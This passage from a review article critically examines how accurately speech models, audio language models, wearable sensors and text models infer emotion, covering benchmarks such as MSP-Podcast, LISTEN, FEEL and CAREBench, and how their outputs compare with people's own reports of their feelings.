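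Results based on correct transcripts also overstate how well a model would perform in an app, which has to use automatic ones. On MELD, a third of the words in Whisper's transcripts were wrong, partly because many clips start or stop in the wrong place. Adding the correct transcript to the speech raised the macro F1 of Watawana and colleagues' model by 0.14, but adding the automatic transcript raised it by only 0.06. A user's phone recording might be cleaner than a badly cut television clip, or it might contain traffic noise.

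The best comparison of models on spontaneous speech comes from a 2025 competition on the MSP-Podcast dataset. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93 teams took part and that combinations of audio and text models worked best. The organisers kept the test labels secret and chose 400 clips for each of eight emotions, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

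MEDUSA won the category task with a macro F1 of 0.43 and an accuracy of 43%. It combines 14 DeepSER models. Its designers trained it on the full split of labellers' votes, so a clip with two votes for happy and one for neutral counts as two-thirds happy. When they used only the winning label, which hides disagreement between listeners, F1 fell by about 8% on average.

The best entry for the scales came from Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*. Their pair of models, built on WavLM and Whisper with RoBERTa for text, had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.68 for arousal, 0.64 for valence and 0.50 for dominance. In their development tests, adding text to WavLM helped valence about twice as much as arousal. They also found that training on equal numbers of clips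 per emotion raised the CCC for valence from 0.56 to 0.73. Otherwise the model sees more neutral speech than anything else, since it made up 35% of the training clips. (Rare emotions cause trouble outside podcasts too, as Yeung, He and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, found.)

Scores from October 2026 are no higher. *Audio System One Model* (2026) compares several systems on the same MSP-Podcast clips. DeepSER, the architecture inside MEDUSA, had a macro F1 of about 0.40. The paper's own audio model, ASOM, reached 0.38, and an earlier version that also used a transcript reached 0.40. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best audio language model without emotion training, reached 0.31. These figures come from a newer release with different clips, so they don't prove that progress has stopped, but they show no large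 improvement from audio language models.

The comparison also covers how well each model's probabilities match the spread of listeners' votes. Every untrained audio language model did worse than a baseline that always gave each emotion its overall frequency, so if an app displays "72% anxious" from such a model, the number means very little. ASOM did much better than the baseline. It was also faster, scoring 20 questions about a clip in 13 milliseconds, compared with 230 to 545 milliseconds for the audio language models.

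### Do audio language models use tone?

A voice model could reach many of these scores by recognising the words and ignoring the tone. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, October 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark that separates the two. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips that average 3.5 seconds.

In the neutral-text condition, actors say sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones, so only the voice conveys the emotion. In the matched condition, words and voice express the same emotion. The mismatched condition uses sarcasm and irony from television, where words and voice conflict. A final set contains laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. For the first three conditions, the models received the transcript, the audio or both. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the score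 for always choosing the most common answer.

| Condition and input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-Omni-30B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text: transcript | 96.6 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.2 | 100 |
| Neutral text: audio | 34.9 | 25.6 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Neutral text: both | 41.7 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 15.2 | 16.9 |
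| Matched: transcript | 38.8 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 36.4 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Matched: audio | 37.6 | 30.7 | 42.4 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 26.5 |
| Matched: both | 40.2 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 36.0 | 26.5 |
| Mismatched: transcript | 31.8 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 39.0 |
| Mismatched: audio | 36.9 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| Mismatched: both | 42.6 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| Sounds without words: audio | 15.7 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 32.6 |

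Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% when given only a neutral transcript, where the correct answer is always "neutral", and 34.9% when given audio, where the correct answer is the emotion the actor performed. These are different tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Better evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which identified 34.0% of the performed emotions from the audio of neutral sentences but only 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The recordings were the same and the transcript added no new information, so the neutral wording must have made the model rely less on tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, but it too answered "neutral" for a large share of clips in which the actor sounded emotional.

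The matched condition allows a fair comparison because the correct answer is the same for every type of input. Adding audio to the transcript raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models "transcribe" more than they "listen".

That conclusion fits most of the results, but not all. On sarcastic clips with audio, the models often chose "ridicule" or "frustration", which suggests that they detected something odd in the delivery even if they couldn't identify what the person felt. However, only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly did better than always giving the most common answer, and only when it also had the transcript. Laughs and sighs contain no words, so the poor scores on them can't come from relying on words and point to a simpler weakness in interpreting sound. The conditions also use different recordings, which are mostly acted in the neutral-text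 set, so comparing conditions partly means comparing datasets.

LISTEN covers models from 2025, and newer ones may use tone better. Jing and Laban's October 2026 study tests a more recent model on a related question.

### When words and tone disagree

Jing and Laban tested whether conflict between words and voice already present in ordinary datasets makes errors more likely. They first scored each clip's words and voice separately on valence, arousal and dominance. The scores for the words were lexicon averages, and those for the voice came from a wav2vec 2.0 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on MSP-Podcast. They then calculated d, the Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores.

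Suppose the words of "I'm fine" score 0.6, −0.2 and 0.3, and the flat voice scores −0.1, −0.4 and −0.1. The distance is then √(0.49 + 0.04 + 0.16), or 0.83. To decide whether that is large, Jing and Laban fit two overlapping bell curves to the distances in their training clips, one for clips whose words and voice roughly agree and one for clips where they don't. The incongruence probability is the second curve's share of the total height at d:

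p = w₂N₂(d) ÷ [w₁N₁(d) + w₂N₂(d)]

Here N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the two curves and w₁ and w₂ are the proportions of clips they represent. If the curves had equal weights, centres at 0.4 and 0.9, and standard deviations of 0.2, "I'm fine" would have an incongruence probability of about 0.90. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Two people judged whether words and voice matched in 180 eNTERFACE clips. They called about 16% of the low-scoring clips mismatched, compared with 85% to 92% of those with medium or high scores. The judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.46), so no score could match both perfectly.

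Jing and Laban then tested GPT-audio on eNTERFACE, MELD and CMU-MOSEI. They controlled for the true emotion, the prompt, the length of the clip and how typical its words and voice were of an emotion. When GPT-audio received both transcript and audio, each increase of one standard deviation in the incongruence score multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 on eNTERFACE, 1.15 on MELD and 1.20 on CMU-MOSEI. This effect is modest, since an increase of that size would raise a 40% error rate to between 43% and 45%.

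Not all the other models confirm this. In a simpler analysis, Qwen2-Audio made more errors on conflicting eNTERFACE clips. Its successor, Qwen2.5-Omni, had a similar ratio of 1.14 on MELD, but the sample was too small to rule out chance, and it showed no effect on CMU-MOSEI. GLM-4-Voice showed no clear effect on either MELD or CMU-MOSEI, but it was right on only about a third of those clips, so there was little accuracy for a conflict to reduce.

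The cause of the extra errors is less certain. Jing and Laban suggest that the models have trouble reconciling two sources of evidence, because a model that ignored the voice should do no worse with audio than without it. The eNTERFACE results support this argument, since GPT-audio made fewer errors on more incongruent clips when it had only the transcript. On CMU-MOSEI, the odds of an error rose with incongruence by a factor of 1.22 with the transcript alone, about the same as with audio, which suggests that the more incongruent clips had harder words. The MELD effect also disappeared when Jing and Laban used a different model to score the voice, and the CMU-MOSEI effect disappeared when they counted GPT-audio's refusals and unusable replies as errors.

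Supervised classifiers showed the opposite pattern. Jing and Laban trained three on eNTERFACE using only the six numbers for each clip, three for the words and three for the voice. Logistic regression reached 85% accuracy, a support vector machine 89% and a small neural network 96%, and all three did better on clips where words and voice conflicted. A trained classifier can use a large gap between words and voice as a clue. If anguished actors in the training data often say mild words in a strained voice, the classifier can learn to label that combination as sadness.

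This shows that conflicting clips still contain enough information to identify the emotion. But audio language models may not be at fault in how they combine words and voice, because the classifiers were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset and the language models were not. eNTERFACE also repeats a small set of scripted sentences, so a classifier could partly identify the sentence from its word scores and infer the emotion paired with it, a shortcut that wouldn't exist in real conversation.

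An app that ignores the voice can misread a user's emotion. In about 24% of the MELD lines where voice and transcript conflicted, the voice indicated the right emotion while the transcript was misleading. Jing and Laban suggest treating a high incongruence score as a warning that the model's answer may be unreliable. A chatbot could respond by asking the user what they meant.

### What listeners' labels can measure

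For some purposes, it is enough for a model to predict well how listeners would describe a short clip. For example, a coach helping someone to sound less irritable on the phone cares about how that person comes across.

Such scores are still meaningful when agreement is low, because a majority vote of five people is steadier than any one person's label. But low agreement limits which clips researchers can score, and the 2025 competition left out clips with no majority label, which were 19% of the training data. An app can't leave out such clips, and its users probably produce plenty of them. On the remaining clips, some of a model's measured error may come from unreliable labels. In *Detecting Emotion Primitives from Speech and their use in discerning Categorical Emotions* (2020), a model's valence scores on MSP-Podcast improved as labellers agreed more, while its arousal scores stayed about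 the same.

A test with equal numbers of clips for each emotion is also unlike daily life. Suppose a model recognises 43% of clips of every emotion, as MEDUSA does on average, and its mistakes are spread evenly. In the balanced test, 43% of the clips it labels sad would be sad. In the training data, where 7.5% of clips were labelled sad, only about 30% would be. For disgust, the label on 1.7% of training clips, the share correctly identified would fall to about 8%.

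The clips also don't resemble a conversation with someone the listener knows. When Jing and Laban gave GPT-audio the preceding lines of dialogue from MELD, its accuracy with audio rose from 52% to 57%. A friend would know how the speaker usually sounds too, and no collection of podcast clips tests for that.

The largest limitation of these datasets is that nobody asked the speakers how they felt. If five strangers hear "I'm fine" and label it "neutral", a model that predicts "neutral" is scored as correct, even if the speaker was close to tears.

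## How wearable models perform on laboratory and field datasets

Many wearable datasets include wearers' own reports of how they felt, which the speech datasets lack. Others assign labels by task, so they count everyone who gave a speech as stressed. In both cases, the model uses two indirect signals, light reflected from the wrist and the electrical conductance of the skin.

### From light and sweat to a label

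Each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the wrist. This blood absorbs some of the watch's light, so less is reflected back to the sensor. The sensor's readings form a wave with one cycle per beat, and software filters out changes too slow or too fast to be a pulse. Al Ghoul (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, kept only frequencies of 0.7 to 3.7 cycles per second (roughly 40 to 220 beats per minute) and cut the signal into 60-second windows.

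The software then locates each beat and measures the gaps. If three gaps in a row last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, their average of 813 gives a heart rate of 74. Successive gaps differ by 50 and 60 milliseconds, so RMSSD is √[(50² + 60²) ÷ 2], or about 55 milliseconds. (A real estimate needs many more beats.)

Researchers can also split heart rate variability by frequency. Fluctuations of 0.15 to 0.4 cycles per second mostly reflect the parasympathetic nervous system, so researchers often use them as a sign of relaxation. Al Ghoul measured them with a chest strap while people did a stressful maths test and then visited a virtual beach. The fluctuations rose by 44% on an unscented beach and by 109% on a scented one, but people rated the two beaches about equally relaxing (7.3 and 7.7 out of 10, a difference that could be chance). Al Ghoul concludes that scent relaxes people subconsciously,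 but the scent may just have made them breathe more deeply, which raises the same measure.

Software separates skin conductance into a slow-moving level and the brief rises that follow bursts of sweat-gland activity, then counts the rises and measures their height and length. The FEEL benchmark of Singh and colleagues uses 15 skin features and 36 pulse features. A classifier such as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns which combinations of features go with each label.

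### Motion, exercise, caffeine and missing data

Movement shifts the sensor and the blood in the arm. A filter can't remove all of the resulting noise, because a jogger's 160 steps a minute fall within the range of a normal pulse. If the software misses one beat, two gaps of 800 milliseconds become one of 1,600, and variability seems to jump. Singh and colleagues cite errors of more than 30 milliseconds in variability measures, which is large compared with the 55 milliseconds in the example above. They also cite field studies in which failing to remove bad stretches of skin data lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

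The amount of bad data is hard to estimate. The software that Singh and colleagues used found artefacts in 100% of the pulse recordings from MAUS, where people sat doing a memory task, and in none from UBFC-Phys, where they gave speeches. Yet models predicted arousal well from the MAUS pulse data (F1 0.82) and badly from the UBFC-Phys pulse data (0.34). The software assessed 60 samples at a time, which is under a second of pulse data from a common research wristband, so I put little weight on its percentages.

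A motion sensor can help an app rule out exercise, but some research datasets label exercise itself as emotion. For the ScientISST MOVE dataset, Singh and colleagues labelled running and jumping as high arousal and negative valence, and walking as low arousal and positive valence. In the Exercise dataset, a cyclist's first two sprints count as positive and the later ones as negative. The best arousal model scored 0.88 on ScientISST MOVE, but it may only have learned to detect exertion.

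Caffeine is harder to allow for because motion sensors don't detect it. Google lists it among the possible triggers of its stress alert, but none of the labelling rules in FEEL takes it into account, so the scores don't show how caffeine affects a model's predictions. Temperature affects both signals, since heat makes people sweat and cold narrows the blood vessels near the skin, which weakens the pulse wave.

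Missing data is another problem. In the ADARP study, 11 people recovering from alcohol use disorder answered four prompts a day for up to 14 days, for a possible total of 616 answers. FEEL reports 17 usable segments from this dataset. In Dapper, a five-day study of daily life, only 88 of 142 participants had wristband data. Even when both the wearable data and an answer exist, the answer may not describe the person's mood when the data was recorded. For these two datasets, Singh and colleagues applied each answer to the two hours before the prompt and the 15 minutes after it, although a person can become furious and calm down again in that time.

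### Why laboratory stress is easy to detect

WESAD, the dataset usually used to test these models, avoids most of these problems. Its 15 participants (12 men and 3 women, according to *From Stress to Affect*) wore good sensors for one supervised session, in which they rested, watched comedy, spoke in public and meditated.

The stress task in WESAD is a strong stressor that lasts for minutes and starts at a known time. It also differs from the other tasks in ways that have little to do with stress. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (2025) describes the comparison condition as sitting or standing while reading. Someone giving a speech in the stress task breathes differently and probably gestures, so a model could score well by detecting that a person is talking. An app used at home has to distinguish stress from everyday activities such as talking to a friend or carrying shopping,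 which WESAD does not include.

A wearable model's score can depend heavily on how the test data are chosen. Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, trained a small neural network to sort wrist skin conductance into baseline, stress and amusement. Macro F1 was 0.997 when they split the windows at random, so that the same people were in the training and test data, but 0.58 when they tested the same model on people who were not in the training data.

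### The FEEL benchmark

Singh and colleagues ran 16 models on 19 datasets, using skin conductance, pulse or both. Nine were conventional classifiers and neural networks, which they tested on each person in turn after training on the others. The other seven were versions of CLSP, a model already trained on data from 37 people watching virtual-reality videos to match body signals to written descriptions of feelings. One version had no further training. They trained the other six on 5%, 25% or 50% of the labelled examples from half of a dataset's participants and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

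The table gives the highest F1 that any model reached with any of the three inputs. It also gives the F1 for always predicting the same class, calculated from the published number of segments in each class.

| Dataset | People | Setting | Source of label | Arousal: best model | Arousal: same answer | Valence: best model | Valence: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 15 | Lab | Task | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
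| EMOGNITION | 43 | Lab | Task | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UBFC-Phys | 56 | Lab | Task | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VERBIO | 49 | Lab | Self-report | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| PhyMER | 30 | Lab | Self-report | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| EmoWear | 48 | Lab | Self-report | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MAUS | 22 | Lab | Task | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CLAS | 62 | Lab | Task | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
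| CASE | 30 | Lab | Self-report | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| CEAP-360VR | 32 | Lab | Self-report | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| MOCAS | 21 | Lab | Self-report | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Unobtrusive | 24 | Lab and home | Task | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ScientISST MOVE | 15 | Semi-realistic | Task | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ForDigitStress | 38 | Semi-realistic | Expert | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
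| Exercise | 30–36 | Semi-realistic | Task | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| NURSE | 15 | Real life | Self-report | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| LAUREATE | 44 | Real life | Self-report | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Dapper | 88 | Real life | Self-report | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ADARP | 11 | Real life | Self-report | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

In 21 of the 38 comparisons, the same answer every time does as well as the best model or better. This is possible because these F1 scores count only one of the two classes: high arousal and, it appears, positive valence. The Singh and colleagues supplement contains a clear example. On LAUREATE, one model was right about valence 72% of the time and had an F1 of 0, because it never gave the answer that counts. When the counted class is common, always choosing it earns a high F1. (The published scores are averages over people or groups, so differences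 of a few hundredths mean little.)

About 90% of Dapper's segments and 82% of MOCAS's belong to the counted class, which is enough to explain the strong valence scores on both datasets. Singh and colleagues instead attribute the Dapper scores to timely self-reports and the MOCAS scores to valence being easier for people to report. WESAD's classes are balanced, and 0.98 is far above the 0.67 baseline, so the models tested on it did learn to tell the tasks apart.

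The table also probably contains at least one mistake. The accuracy and F1 behind NURSE's 0.62 for valence are identical to the figures for UBFC-Phys, and the next best NURSE score is about 0.40. I'd also be careful with the 0.99 on ForDigitStress. A random forest using pulse data scored 0.28 there until Singh and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer class. An increase that large could mean that synthetic examples, or examples closely related to them, ended up in the test data.

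### Choosing the best of many models

Each score in the table is the highest of up to 45, from 16 models on each signal alone and 13 on both together. Chance will have raised some of those 45 scores. If 16 models all had a true F1 of 0.60, and chance moved each test score independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would average about 0.69. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it grows when there is little data. ADARP has only three segments in the counted valence class, so getting one more of them right can change which model scores highest.

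The best-performing model also varies from one dataset to the next, and a developer can ship only one. A fair estimate of performance would come from choosing the model on some people's data and then testing it once on other people's. Singh and colleagues show the range of possible results, which is useful for researchers, but their highest scores are not a reliable guide to how a product would perform.

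### Forcing different labels into two classes

To compare the datasets, Singh and colleagues had to label data from film clips, job interviews and stress diaries as high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. Some of these labels conflict. They labelled sitting quietly as negative in WESAD, reasoning that people may have been dreading what came next, but as positive in UBFC-Phys. In CASE, they labelled a clip negative if its rating fell below the overall average, even if the viewer mildly enjoyed it. In ADARP, they labelled anxiety as high arousal but stress and feeling overwhelmed as low arousal, to balance the classes.

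In VERBIO, a dataset of people speaking in public, arousal and valence are almost interchangeable because the labelling rule marks stressed periods as high arousal and negative valence, and unstressed periods as low arousal and positive valence. Yet the best F1 is 0.83 for arousal and only 0.40 for valence. Singh and colleagues attribute the low valence score to mild emotional variation. A simpler explanation is that F1 was calculated on the common class for arousal but on the rare class for valence. Macro F1 would have avoided this problem by averaging the scores for both classes.

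The gap between 0.98 on WESAD and 0.40 on VERBIO reflects differences in labels and class balance as well as in difficulty, so it does not measure how much harder real feelings are to detect.

### Moving between settings, ages and genders

Developers usually train an app's model on one group of people and sell the app to another, so the transfer tests in FEEL matter more than the single-dataset scores. Strangely, scores were lower when the training and test data both came from real life than when they came from different settings. When Singh and colleagues trained on three of the real-life datasets and tested on the fourth, the best F1 was 0.49 for arousal and 0.42 for valence. Models trained on semi-realistic data, such as job interviews and cycling, reached 0.88 for valence on the real-life data. Training on real-life data and testing on laboratory data gave 0.79.

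Singh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the variability of real life. They think this variability also helps models trained on real-life data work elsewhere, and that semi-realistic tasks help laboratory-trained models work in real life. This could be right, but variability in the test data should hurt every model tested on it, including those trained on interviews.

The comparison is uneven. The results within a setting come from only two models, a random forest and a small neural network, while the transfer results are the best of about nine, including the fine-tuned versions of CLSP. Dapper shows how much this can matter, because it is the only dataset in its device group. Its within-group valence score was 0.52, while the best of all the models reached 0.94 on the same dataset, with no change of setting. Always predicting the class that the score counts would have given 0.95.

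How the datasets are combined may matter as much. The within-setting scores are averages over datasets. Always giving the counted valence answer would average 0.49 over the four real-life datasets but score 0.83 on their pooled segments, because Dapper supplies 70% of them. If the transfer scores come from pooled segments, most of the gap between 0.42 and 0.88 could come from the pooling. The 0.79 for transfer from real life to the laboratory is stronger evidence, since the same calculation gives only 0.69 there. It is some evidence of real transfer, though it is still the best score of several models.

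The age and gender results have the same problem. For arousal, models did about equally well within and across genders, with an F1 of roughly 0.50 to 0.56. For valence, models trained on men and tested on women, or the reverse, scored 0.69 to 0.71, while models trained and tested on the same gender scored at most 0.55. Valence scores were also higher across age groups (18 to 25 and older) than within them, at 0.67 to 0.73 compared with at most 0.57. Singh and colleagues conclude that signs of valence carry over between groups better than signs of arousal.

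It would be odd if men's data predicted women's feelings better than women's data did. Again, the within-group tests used two models and the transfers used more. Always giving the counted answer would also score about 0.73 for valence on the pooled age or gender datasets. I don't think these results show whether a model works equally well for men and women, or for young and old.

### Personal calibration

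People differ a great deal in how much they sweat. Suppose one person's skin conductance runs from 1 to 3 microsiemens and another's from 8 to 14. A model that expects the first range will treat the second person as permanently aroused. The usual remedy is to normalise each reading to the person's own range:

z = (reading − person's mean) ÷ person's standard deviation

Chai and colleagues tested on WESAD how much it helps to normalise signals with the wearer's own statistics, holding everything else fixed. Macro F1 was 0.50 with statistics from other people and 0.68 with the wearer's own. For a model first trained to detect artefacts, which experts had marked in 74.5 hours of recordings from 43 other people, the scores were 0.58 and 0.70. Artefact training therefore makes up for some of the missing calibration on first use, before the wearer's own statistics are available.

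This kind of calibration needs no emotion labels, which makes it attractive for an app. But Chai and colleagues used each person's whole recording, including the part after the moment being classified, which a watch can't do. A watch could instead record a baseline over the first few hours or days, though they don't establish how long it would need. Calibration also made little difference on a second dataset, of 26 people doing stress tests and two kinds of exercise, where the plain model's score went from 0.51 to 0.49 and the pretrained model's from 0.53 to 0.55.

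WESAD may be an unusually easy test because everyone did the same calm and stressful tasks, so each person's range of readings is roughly comparable. In ordinary life, someone might start wearing a watch during a terrible month, and the app would treat that month as normal. Someone else might have a quiet week, and normalising their data would make small changes look large.

Readers often can't tell whether a published score includes calibration. Chai and colleagues checked 50 WESAD studies and found that only five stated which data were used for normalisation. Singh and colleagues report that they scaled features by participant, so FEEL's scores for conventional models apply to a system that already has data on the wearer's range, which an app lacks on its first day.

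Fine-tuning goes further by adjusting the model itself, which requires labels. In FEEL, those labels came from other participants in the same dataset, so the model adapted to the study rather than to the individual. On WESAD, CLSP's F1 score for predicting valence from skin conductance was 0.68 without fine-tuning and 0.83 after fine-tuning on half of the training examples.

To fine-tune a model on one user, an app would have to collect that person's reports, including some from bad moments. The model would also need to be tested on data from a later day, because signal windows from one session can be nearly identical. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) extracted about 736 60-second windows per person from WESAD, with neighbouring windows overlapping by 57 seconds.

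### Large pretrained models

Foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large datasets before being trained for a particular task, could reduce the need for labels. *PPG-Distill* (2025) lists several for pulse data. Apple trained one on data from more than 140,000 watch users, PaPaGei was trained on 57,000 hours of clinical recordings, and Pulse-PPG was trained only on data from daily life, which made it more robust to movement.

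These results don't establish that wearable models can recognise emotion or mood. The closest common test is stress detection. *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025) used recordings from 122 smartwatch wearers and the WESAD dataset. For WESAD, it combined resting and watching comedy into a single "non-stress" category, so a model can pass the test without distinguishing a pleasant state from a neutral one. *Unlocking the Specialization Capability of PPG Foundation Models for Wearable Signals* (2026) also identifies a gap in testing on wearable data from real clinical settings.

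More unlabelled data may not be enough, either. When Chai and colleagues pretrained their network on the 43-person recordings without the experts' marks, macro F1 on WESAD rose by less than 0.01, compared with 0.08 when they used the marks. Their dataset was tiny compared with Apple's, and a larger one might do better. But however well a model learns the shape of a pulse, it has no information about what the person was feeling unless somebody asked them.

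## Studies that compare the inference with what people say they feel

Several research groups collected posts, recordings or watch data from people who also reported their own feelings, then checked whether a model's output matched those reports. The groups measured agreement in different ways, so their results can't be ranked exactly. Agreement is highest when people have described an event in some detail and lowest for a watch's stress score.

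### Posts, chats and stories

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 American social media users upload screenshots of 729 of their own posts from the past year. The users labelled each post with every emotion it expressed from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Six strangers then labelled the same post, three who shared the writer's age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the same instructions as the strangers. The table compares the majority vote of each group with the writer's own labels.

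| Who labelled the post | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models did better only in recall, finding half of the emotions that authors named while the strangers found about a quarter. But 62% of the emotions the models assigned were ones the author had not chosen, which is no better than the result for similar people. The voting may also have favoured the models. A label counted only if most of the group chose it, and people agreed less often than the models did, so the vote probably removed more of the people's correct answers.

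Both people and models did badly on relief, realisation and neutral. On grief and sadness, which matter a good deal to a mental health app, people similar to the author did at least as well as the models. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race helped only slightly.

The people who wrote the posts in this study reported which emotions each post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it. Somebody who posted a cheerful holiday photo on a miserable day could correctly tick "joy". The study therefore tests whether readers can identify the emotion a writer meant to express, and the gap between a post and the writer's actual feelings could be wider than the one it measures.

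*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) reports a different result for neutral messages. Its 179 participants typed to what they believed was a customer-service chatbot (a person was writing the replies) and afterwards labelled the emotions in their first conversation. Their labels differed notably from those of outsiders, but matched best for neutral, gratitude and anger. This may be because customers asking about a refund mostly state facts, and customers tend to put thanks and anger into words. People seldom post on social media without an emotion to express. Messages to a wellbeing chatbot could resemble either customer-service messages or social media posts.

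Newer models can beat human readers when they have more text. For the CAREBench dataset, Sun and colleagues collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in Britain and the United States, who also chose their emotions from a list and rated the strength of each. Five strangers each read 500 of these accounts and guessed the writers' answers. For negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a macro F1 of 0.51 and GPT-5.2 had 0.50, compared with 0.45 for the strangers. The models also judged the strength of negative feelings better, with a typical error of about a quarter of the scale, while the strangers' was about a third.

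For positive emotions, the ranking depends on how the scores are averaged. When each emotion counted equally, Claude scored 0.50, GPT-5.2 0.48 and the strangers 0.47. When each account counted equally, the strangers scored 0.62, GPT-5.2 0.56 and Claude 0.49. The models often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration.

These scores don't show how much models improved after 2024, because the texts and the lists of emotions differ from those in the social media study. The accounts are also close to ideal material for inferring emotion, with far more detail than a message like "I'm fine". People picked an event worth telling, and a chatbot asked questions to draw out the details, then assembled their answers into a short text.

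In CAREBench, Sun and colleagues also had each model write its own explanation of how the person saw the event, then choose emotions with that explanation as input. F1 for negative emotions, averaged over accounts, fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and by about 0.06 for Claude. The generated explanations tended to exaggerate the emotion. Explanations written by the people themselves did not cause this drop, and they raised macro F1 for most of the models. A chatbot that reasons about a user before replying therefore probably gains more by asking the user than by elaborating on its own guess.

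### What speakers feel and what listeners hear

For voice, El-Tawil and colleagues tested models trained on strangers' labels for podcast clips against speakers' ratings of themselves. They used two sets of recordings, the first of which, MuSE, contains 273 unacted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their valence and arousal straight after each one. The second was the part of IEMOCAP in which the actors rated themselves. The table shows agreement as a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for one voice model (WavLM) and one text model (ModernBERT).

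| What is compared | MuSE arousal | MuSE valence | IEMOCAP arousal | IEMOCAP valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers and speakers | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Voice model and observers | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Voice model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Text model and observers | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Text model and speakers | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

In MuSE, the voice model detected much of the arousal that listeners heard, but its scores were almost unrelated to how worked up the speakers said they were. The listeners' own ratings correlated slightly negatively with the speakers', so even a model that matched the listeners perfectly would fail to predict the arousal speakers reported. For valence, most of the models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' ratings, close to the listeners' 0.35, so further training on listeners' labels could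 improve them only a little.

IEMOCAP gave better results partly because of how its actors rated themselves. They watched their recordings first, so they judged the performance from the outside, much as an observer would. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is the likely reason that self-reports and observer labels agree more closely there. Acting probably helped too. The ratings also differ in length, since an IEMOCAP rating covers about four seconds of speech, while a MuSE rating covers two minutes in which the speaker may have become agitated and calmed down again. Because the datasets differ in all these ways, the comparison can't show which matters most.

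Training on self-reports doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained the voice model further on the IEMOCAP actors' self-reports, its valence score on MuSE dropped from 0.26 to 0.04. The text models changed much less. A developer who wants a voice model to predict real feelings would apparently need self-reports from people who weren't acting.

Valence results were better on personally significant content, but this finding depended on significance ratings from gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI language model that rated each monologue from 1 to 5. Agreement between the same model's valence scores and the speakers' own was 0.8 for the most significant monologues, 0.49 for the next level down, and near zero for the two lowest levels.

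Some of this rise could come from the measure itself. The CCC increases when people's true ratings are more spread out, even if the model's errors stay the same size. For example, if a model's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the CCC is 0.33 when the true ratings have a standard deviation of half a point, and 0.89 when they have one of two points. People who talk about a divorce or a new baby may well give more extreme ratings than people who describe their commute. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE (0.01), but very high and very low ratings would cancel out in that calculation. Each level also has only about 55 of the 273 monologues on average.

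Even so, an app could use the pattern by withholding its estimate during small talk. A reply such as "I'm fine" would presumably fall at the lowest level, where the model's estimate is useless.

### Watches in daily life

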